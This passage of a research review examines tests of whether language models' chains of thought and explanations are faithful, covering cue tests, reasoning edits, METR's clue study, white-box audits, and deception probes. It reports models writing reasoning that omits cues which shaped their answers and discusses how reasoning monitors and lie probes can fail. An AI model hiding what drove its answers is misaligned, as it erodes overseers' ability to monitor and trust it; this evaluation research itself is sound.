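The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by phrases and panel but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4, and OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young did not check the methods against human labels and does not claim that any of them is correct. The panel was given only 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, so it could have missed acknowledgements in longer ones.

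### Editing the written reasoning

A tester can also keep the question the same and change the model's stated reasoning. This is like switching off "red light" by hand in the driving model and observing the head's output.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answers depended on its stated reasoning. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In a second version, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model followed the faulty reasoning to 6%, which was not one of the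 answer options, and chose 4.67%.

The table shows four of the eight tasks. The last two columns show how often the answer changed, averaged over all the points where the researchers cut the text or inserted a mistake. A score of 0 means the answer never changed.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
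| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model gave nearly the same answers to school science questions whatever its reasoning contained, but its algebra answers depended much more on the reasoning. Reasoning also had a considerable effect on its logic answers, even though it hardly improved their accuracy.

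Two further versions tested whether the reasoning text helped the model in hidden ways. One replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to test whether the model merely benefits from extra computation before it answers. The dots did not improve accuracy. The other reworded the reasoning to test for a verbal equivalent of information leakage, in which the choice of words carries information that a reader can't see. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the model did not seem to depend on information hidden in the wording.

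If a model's answer stays the same after every edit to its stated reasoning, the model did not need that reasoning, but the reasoning could still correctly describe how it reached the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled can be faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank add that the test relies on the assumption that the model needs the reasoning, so a model may score worse when a question is easy for it.

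If editing a model's stated reasoning changes its answer, the reasoning affected the answer, but it may still omit other influences. For example, a model told that a professor favors answer B might write a one-sided argument for B without mentioning the professor, and then follow that argument. It would pass the editing test because changing the argument would change the answer, but it would fail the cue test because the argument leaves out the professor's opinion.

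Edits can also produce text unlike anything the model encountered in training, as black discs did for bird photographs. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) describe the same problem for tests that delete important words from an input. They address it by training the model on inputs with missing words, which a customer of a remote service cannot do. The customer also needs to replace the model's reasoning with an edited version, which a service that only accepts questions does not allow.

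### Predicting answers to related questions

If an explanation reports what decided one case, it should help a reader predict similar cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) turned this into two requirements: an explanation should allow predictions about inputs the reader hasn't seen, and those predictions should be right.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. The researchers pick a second patient who differs in at most two recorded features. Another model, the predictor, sees the first decision and predicts what the original model will decide about the second patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that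 the explanations deliver:

G = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without),

where A is the predictor's accuracy. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they deliver 10 of a possible 30 points, so G is 33%.

Across 7,000 pairs from seven datasets, G ranged from 11% to 37%, and accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Explanations written by other models that had made the same decision helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that self-explanations contain information about the model that wrote them, beyond a plausible argument for its answer.

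Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the vehicle continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it steered into the men. On the income task, changes in sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more common, but a change in education level raised the risk by about 40%.

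A stated reason can predict a model's outputs without being the real one, because it can cite a feature that is merely correlated with the one the model uses, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail study. Mayne and colleagues took their comparison cases from real data, which preserves many such correlations. This makes the cases realistic, but it also makes a false reason more likely to pass the test.

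The gains may also be limited to simple decisions about structured records. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied mistakes and unusual behaviour on open-ended prompts. Across five predictors, explanations from two Qwen models did not improve predictions. Training the Qwen models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

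### Consistent or faithful?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because the tests compare one output with another. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A model could use different internal processes to produce its answer and its explanation, and the two could still agree in every test.

The paper compared eight existing tests on 11 open models. On one language task, between 1% and 65% of the explanations from a version of LLaMA 2 counted as faithful, depending on the test. GPT-2, an old and weak model, scored 100% on the cue test and 0% on the test that cuts the reasoning short. The edits in both tests left its answers unchanged, which the cue test counts as a pass and the other counts as a failure.

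Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, needs no edits. It calculates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. If the answer depends on three words in shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the explanation in shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the result is 0.26. The method requires the model's probabilities for each word, which many commercial services don't provide. Parcalabescu and Frank describe it as a step closer to the model's workings but still a measure of self-consistency.

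One response is to call these tests consistency tests and pursue consistency anyway. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) treats several of them as forms of self-consistency and proposes training models to satisfy them. But a model may learn to pass one test without giving better explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), training for one faithfulness measure did not consistently improve the others.

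Mayne and colleagues instead consider an explanation faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, which they argue can be measured from outputs alone. This standard is reasonable for a doctor who wants to know when a model's advice will change. It is less satisfactory for an auditor who suspects that a provider has trained its model to give harmless reasons, because the auditor is concerned with how the model behaves in cases nobody has tried.

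Test results also differ on whether larger models explain themselves better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, and larger models succeeded more often. The table compares this result with the earlier ones.

| Source | What it measured | Effect of model size |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Whether reasoning changes the answer | Less often at 175 billion parameters than at 13 billion, on 7 of 8 tasks |
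| Parcalabescu and Frank | Self-consistency on several tests | No trend |
| Young | Whether reasoning acknowledges a cue | No clear relationship |
| Mayne and colleagues | Whether explanations improve predictions | Improvement within the Qwen 3 family, no clear trend among proprietary models |
| *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* | Whether a model's own edits change its prediction | About 12 percentage points higher for each doubling |

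These results may be compatible. A larger model can answer more questions without written reasoning, which lowers its score on the editing test. It may also be better at working out which edit would change its answer. A claim that one model is "more faithful" than another is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

### What silence about a cue proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A few sentences cannot describe everything that happens inside a large network, so an explanation may omit a cue and still report other factors that influenced the answer. If they are right, an explanation can be faithful even if it fails the cue test.

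With three small models, the cue test classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful, but many of these passed other tests. In one of these tests, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model.

The researchers also generated 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the cue. They reason that if a model leaves out the cue only to be brief, more attempts should eventually produce a mention. With the professor's opinion as the cue, one model reached almost 90% at k = 16. But a model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its responses would also reach 89%, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89, and a user who sees one response would usually not learn about the cue. For cues in metadata or in marks beside the right option, more attempts made little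 difference for the small models, so by the researchers' reasoning these omissions seem unfaithful.

Their strongest evidence comes from recombining questions and reasoning. Let x be the question without the cue and x_h the question with it, and let c and c_h be the reasoning that the model wrote for each. If p is the probability of the cued answer, the cue has two separate effects:

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

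indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

To measure the indirect effect, researchers remove the professor from the question but keep the argument the model wrote under the professor's influence. If the answer still moves towards B, the argument helped cause the shift. For the three small models, this effect was clearly above zero on every task with the professor cue, even though the arguments did not mention the professor.

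This refutes the claim that reasoning which omits a cue is always added after the decision and has no effect on it. The finding does not help the reader much, because the argument for B still does not mention that the professor's opinion prompted it. An explanation that omits a cue that changed the answer has left out a cause, but the reasons it gives may still be true, and the model may have been unable to report the missing one. Parcalabescu and Frank make this last point about cues that a model may not recognise at all.

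Some of the apparent failures to mention the cue may also be measurement errors. Only 36% of the mentions flagged by Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. The researchers repeated the dot and step-deletion tests on chains of thought that contained none of the cue's words and reached the same conclusions.

### When a task requires written reasoning

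Most cues in these experiments are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied harder ones in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models mathematics questions that they had failed in all ten attempts, each with a clue to the answer. To use some of the clues, the model had to do several steps of arithmetic or solve a riddle. If the model got the answer right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

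METR asked the models to solve each clue without written reasoning, to find out which clues required it. It then examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not solve that way. Only three runs had a chain of thought that plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the main steps of working it out.

METR's relaxed standard of faithfulness is looser than Young's. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7. METR counts this as faithful because the steps are visible, although the stated source is false. Under the strict standard, which requires the reasoning to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues.

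A model's chain of thought may be enough to detect whether it used a clue. METR gave another model the question and the chain of thought but not the clue, and asked whether the solver had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs with a clue and correctly classified 96.2% of those without. The false alarms would matter if clue use were rare. If 10 runs in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would catch nearly all of them but also wrongly flag about 38 others. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have encouraged them to write about the clues more than they otherwise would.

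METR's finding applies only while a model needs to write its reasoning down. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning, even on addition problems of fixed difficulty. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, meaning less useful for checking the model's behaviour. A tester relying on METR's finding should therefore repeat its first step for each new model, by asking for the answer alone and seeing whether the model fails.

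## What does access to the model's internals add?

Almost every test in the last two sections uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more. White-box access would let them read the model's weights, its hidden activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and its gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in any weight or activation. "Outside-the-box" access would add the training data, code and documentation.

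### Which arguments for white-box audits apply to symbols

The broadest argument for access to the internals is that, without further assumptions, a finite number of queries can't guarantee how a model will behave. An auditor who understood the model's computation could predict its behaviour on whole classes of inputs. Casper and colleagues accept that analysing large models this thoroughly is still an open problem, so this argument depends on what future methods might achieve.

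Their more practical points already apply to symbols. White-box access lets an auditor study a model's parts separately, so the auditor can check the detector for a false "red light" even when the head's output is correct. Gradients also make it much easier to search for inputs that cause failures. Raman and colleagues needed them to find small changes outside a concept's region that moved the concept's score by nearly 1.

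For CUB, the documentation would have helped an auditor most, because it would have shown that the concept labels describe species rather than individual birds. The tests with retrained copies did not show this.

One of the paper's examples resembles the problem of symbols that fire for the wrong reasons. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model panders to its users' politics. Queries might turn up examples of pandering, but finding none would not rule it out. But if no classifier could tell from the hidden activations whether a user had said she was conservative or liberal, the model could hardly adjust its answers to what she had said. Similarly, if no information about pedestrians reached the part of a network that computes "red light", pedestrians could not make that symbol fire.

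Training a classifier on a model's hidden activations can reveal a faulty symbol only if the information the symbol should depend on is missing from those activations. A driving model has to detect pedestrians to stop for them, so a classifier would find pedestrians in the activations of both a sound model and a faulty one. Finding nothing is also weak evidence, since a different kind of classifier might succeed.

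Auditors can examine a model's internals without taking a copy of the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analysis on the developer's servers through an interface, or having them visit a secure site, as nuclear inspectors do.

### Reading a shortcut from the weights

Training changes a classifier's weights, and the direction of the change can reveal a shortcut. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, use this to find shortcuts that no image in the dataset exposes. Their method, BEE, relies on models such as CLIP, which convert images and words into comparable lists of numbers called embeddings. It has four steps:

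1. Set the initial weights for each class to the embedding of the class's name, such as "fire truck".
2. Train the classifier on labelled images, so that the weights drift towards whatever helps to predict the label.
3. Collect phrases from automatic captions of the training images, and discard those that describe one of the classes.
4. Score each remaining phrase c for each class k.

The score is

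s = w_k · M(c) − min w_k′ · M(c),

where w_k is the trained weights of class k, M(c) is the embedding of the phrase, and the minimum runs over all classes k′. A phrase scores highly if it is close to the weights of one class and far from those of some other class.

On the 1,000-category version of ImageNet, BEE linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". The researchers checked such links by generating 1,000 images for each prompt and inspecting them by hand. The table shows how often a fine-tuned CLIP model recognised an animal with and without the linked concept in the picture.

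| Animal | Added concept | Correct without it | Correct with it | Share given the linked label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |
| Mexican hairless dog | Reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |

The model gave the label "fire truck" to 93.4% of the images with firemen, but never to the peafowl alone. Adding any large object might lower accuracy, but that would not explain this particular label.

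This confirmation is itself an output test, since it needs only images and predicted labels. An outsider could have run it, but would have had little reason to put a fireman next to a peafowl without first examining the weights. Those weights can come from a model other than the one under audit, because the same images also misled other networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 recognised the peafowl in 30.1% of the images with firemen, and Swin-B, a newer design, in 81.5%. An outsider could therefore look for suspicious associations in a public model and test them on a closed service that may have learned from similar data.

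BEE can also help when the data contain no counterexamples. Păduraru and colleagues removed every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from a training set. Penalising the classifier for relying on the concepts BEE had identified raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when they penalised random concepts.

Some of the shortcuts had much smaller effects. In a set of chest X-ray reports, BEE linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". A classifier gave that label to a sentence saying the examination had found signs of disease. But adding the phrase to every report changed the share of each class that the classifier recognised by only about two percentage points.

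An auditor could in principle apply the same calculation to a concept detector to check whether the weights for "grey legs" had shifted towards "pond". But BEE can find only concepts that appear in the captions, so it would probably miss a blurred background.

### Shortcuts in hidden activations

Another approach is to look for unusual patterns inside the model first and interpret them afterwards. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) did this with models for four medical datasets. One model detects melanoma in photographs of skin, in which plasters often appear beside harmless lesions and rulers beside malignant ones.

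The researchers grouped images by what contributed most to each prediction, so that images the model had judged in an unusual way would stand apart. Grouping by the contributions of individual pixels revealed the black border that some microscopes leave around a picture, which is always in the same place, but images with rulers remained scattered because the rulers' position varies. Grouping by the contributions of hidden features revealed both the border and the rulers. The researchers also grouped the features themselves, which again revealed the rulers, along with a bluish tint.

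None of these searches found every shortcut. In one experiment, the researchers brightened some of the chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. Grouping the images exposed brightness as a shortcut, but grouping the features did not show it clearly. Searching for outliers missed some of the strongest shortcuts, because outliers are rare and a model may use a strong shortcut on most images.

Once a few images with an artefact are known, a simple classifier can learn to separate their hidden activations from those of other images. Its weights form a direction h, called a concept activation vector. For a new image x with hidden activations a(x), the score h · a(x) estimates how strongly the artefact is present. Ranking images by this score revealed rulers and pacemakers that were missing from the existing labels.

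Developers can also remove the direction, though removal may be incomplete. Pahde and colleagues subtracted the direction for the microscope border from the activations of images that seemed to contain it. The skin model then correctly classified 87% of clean images, but only 60% of images when the border was pasted into every class. For a timestamp in images of the digestive tract, the figures were 97% and 92%.

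Pasting in a border and counting errors is another test that needs only outputs. Anyone who suspected that rulers misled the model could paste them beside harmless lesions in the same way. Most of the artefacts in this study were well known or inserted by the researchers, so the results are weaker evidence about whether the searches would reveal a shortcut nobody expected.

### Searching a frozen model

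*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses a trained model's activations and gradients, along with images that have ordinary class labels. The method requires no retraining or examples of the shortcut.

The method first cuts the images into patches and decomposes their activations into about ten directions, such as one for birds and one for the sea. It then takes the images that the model misclassified and calculates how the activations would have to change to make the right label more likely:

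a′ = a − d∇L,

where a is the activations, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and d is the step size. If the model has missed a waterbird standing on land, this correction tends to add "sea". If it has mistaken a landbird over water for a waterbird, the correction tends to remove "sea". A direction's bias score averages how often each of these happens. For example, a direction that the correction adds for 70% of the missed birds and removes for 60% of the false alarms scores 0.65, which is above the threshold of 0.55 that the researchers chose.

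The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group before and after the researchers removed the directions above the threshold. In CelebA, the model must recognise blond hair, and the known shortcut is gender.

| Dataset | Original model | Identified directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The improvement on Waterbirds is convincing. On CelebA, the gain over the original model is clear, but the comparison with random removals means little because their standard error was 17.9 points.

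An output test could have found the Waterbirds shortcut. In Păduraru and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method that looks for patterns in a model's errors identified "forest" for landbirds and "ocean" for waterbirds. Here, internal access mainly added a direction to remove.

Because the method learns from misclassified images, it cannot help with a reasoning shortcut, which causes no label errors.

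### Do the extracted concepts account for the decision?

Researchers can extract concepts from a model's activations after training, but these concepts may not account for its decisions. A common check is to delete a concept, usually by setting its contribution to zero, and see how the output changes. *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025) points out that deletion may leave part of the concept in place or damage other concepts. It can also produce activations unlike those of any real image, the same problem that black discs caused in the bird photographs.

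They instead try to reproduce the model's output from the concepts alone. Their substitute for the model's last layer scores class i as

ŷ_i = Σ_j Σ_k α_ik (h_j · v_ik) s_ikj,

where h_j is the activations at location j in the image and v_ik is the direction of concept k for that class. The importance of the concept is α_ik, and s_ikj is the weight the class gives to finding it at that location. The error is half the total difference between the substitute's probabilities and the model's. If the model gives three classes 70%, 20% and 10%, and the substitute gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, the error is 0.2.

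The table shows the errors for an image classifier. NMF is the kind of decomposition Vitry and colleagues used, CRAFT is a popular method based on it, and OF is the new method. The last two columns use the versions with refitted importances and locations.

| Method | Without refitting | Importances refitted | Locations refitted too | Pictures of clothing | Deliberately misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
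| NMF | 0.933 | 0.303 | 0.097 | 0.254 | 0.712 |
| CRAFT | 0.799 | 0.420 | 0.203 | 0.268 | 0.679 |
| OF | – | 0.123 | 0.023 | 0.070 | 0.388 |

The first column puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because their developers did not design them for this calculation. The refitted versions are a fairer test, but they still have considerable errors on images unlike those used for fitting. OF selects its concepts to minimise the difference between the substitute's class scores and the model's, so its lead on familiar images is unsurprising. Its low error on pictures of clothing, which were not used for fitting, is better evidence for the method.

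However, a low error shows only that the concepts reproduce the output. Kumar and colleagues note that the most faithful explanation of a model is the model itself. With enough concepts, their substitute can match the last layer exactly by copying its weights, which need not correspond to anything a person could name. The driving model's false "red light" would also score perfectly, because it is faithful to the head.

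### Features that respond to words

Language models usually have no layer of named concepts, so researchers look for concepts in their activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a property, such as lying. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and decomposes activations into thousands of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. People or other language models then name each feature after the texts that activate it. In both cases the name comes from examples, and the direction may respond to anything those examples have in common.

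Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that seemed to represent reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they chose the 100 features whose activation differed most between written reasoning and ordinary web text. They then took ordinary text and inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature.

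In the main experiments, inserting the words activated between 45% and 90% of the features. These figures count effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and use the best result from several ways of inserting the words. With a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the range was 23% to 66%.

The researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test 248 of the remaining features. It wrote texts that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and reworded real reasoning until the feature no longer responded. None of the features passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given". The test was demanding, since the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and features with less disputed names might fail it too. Still, the results show that none of these features is a reliable sign of reasoning.

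The paper also explains why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. Training penalises every unit of activation. In a simplified version of the decomposition, a penalty of λ removes any contribution smaller than λ/2 and reduces the others by λ/2. Suppose that reasoning texts share a cue of strength 1, such as the word "wait", while everything else about the reasoning has a combined strength of b = 1, spread over n = 100 directions. Each of these directions then has a typical strength of only 0.1. If λ is 0.4, the cue survives with a strength of 0.8. The share of the squared strength that survives from everything else is at most

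√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / 2b.

Here u is 2, so the share is at most 5.4%. With 400 directions, the share would be below 0.01%. Ma and colleagues use this to motivate their tests, because real training is more complicated. They also accept that a model may represent reasoning across many features at once, which their experiments would not detect.

### Probes for lies and deception

Probes for dishonesty have similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight of them on cases where the true answer lacks a property that true answers usually have. In one test, the model must add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth will misclassify both answers. The other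 tests make the false answer more likely than the true one, or give the model a character who privately believes the false answer.

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all three after training on simple facts that included answers in conflict with an instruction. Better training examples can therefore remove a known confusion, but the researchers tested for only three.

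Different names don't guarantee different measurements either. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared probes for many kinds of deception. Scores from the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. The paper interprets this as evidence of a shared mechanism behind several kinds of deception. A user who saw the "forgery" probe fire would have little reason to prefer that name to "white lie".

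Combining several directions can improve detection. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes that used a single direction scored between 0.61 and 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes that used at least five directions scored above 0.90. But each direction captured only a weak cue, and different kinds of deception needed different probes.

Some probes detect more than wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that identify what capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, a probe was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 38.6% for a classifier that only counted words. On ordinary requests, the figures were 94.0% and 83.3%. The probe must have used information that the word counts missed, but its accuracy was more than 30 points lower on the misleading requests, which suggests that it also relied partly on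 wording.

### Who decides what a symbol should mean?

An auditor with internal access can trace a symbol to the evidence that drives it, as long as she also changes the activations and observes the effect, because a probe may find information that the model never uses. If she removes "sea" from the activations and the predictions improve, she has much stronger evidence that the model relied on it.

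If "enlarged heart" fires because of a pacemaker, the activations can reveal this, but a doctor has to judge whether a pacemaker is acceptable evidence for that symbol. Pahde and colleagues similarly leave it to experts to decide whether an unusual pattern is a shortcut or valid reasoning that the model rarely needs.

Researchers disagree about what a deception probe should flag. When von Klinski and colleagues asked models to play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, they wanted a probe to flag the resulting falsehoods, because users see the same false claims whatever the reason for them. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) also tested probes on role-play, including a medieval peasant, as well as on sarcasm and the translation of deceptive lines. It labels all of these as honest, since the model is not trying to manipulate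 anyone, and counts a probe that fires on them as mistaken. A probe that flagged role-played falsehoods would be right by the first standard and wrong by the second, and measuring its activations could not show which standard to use.
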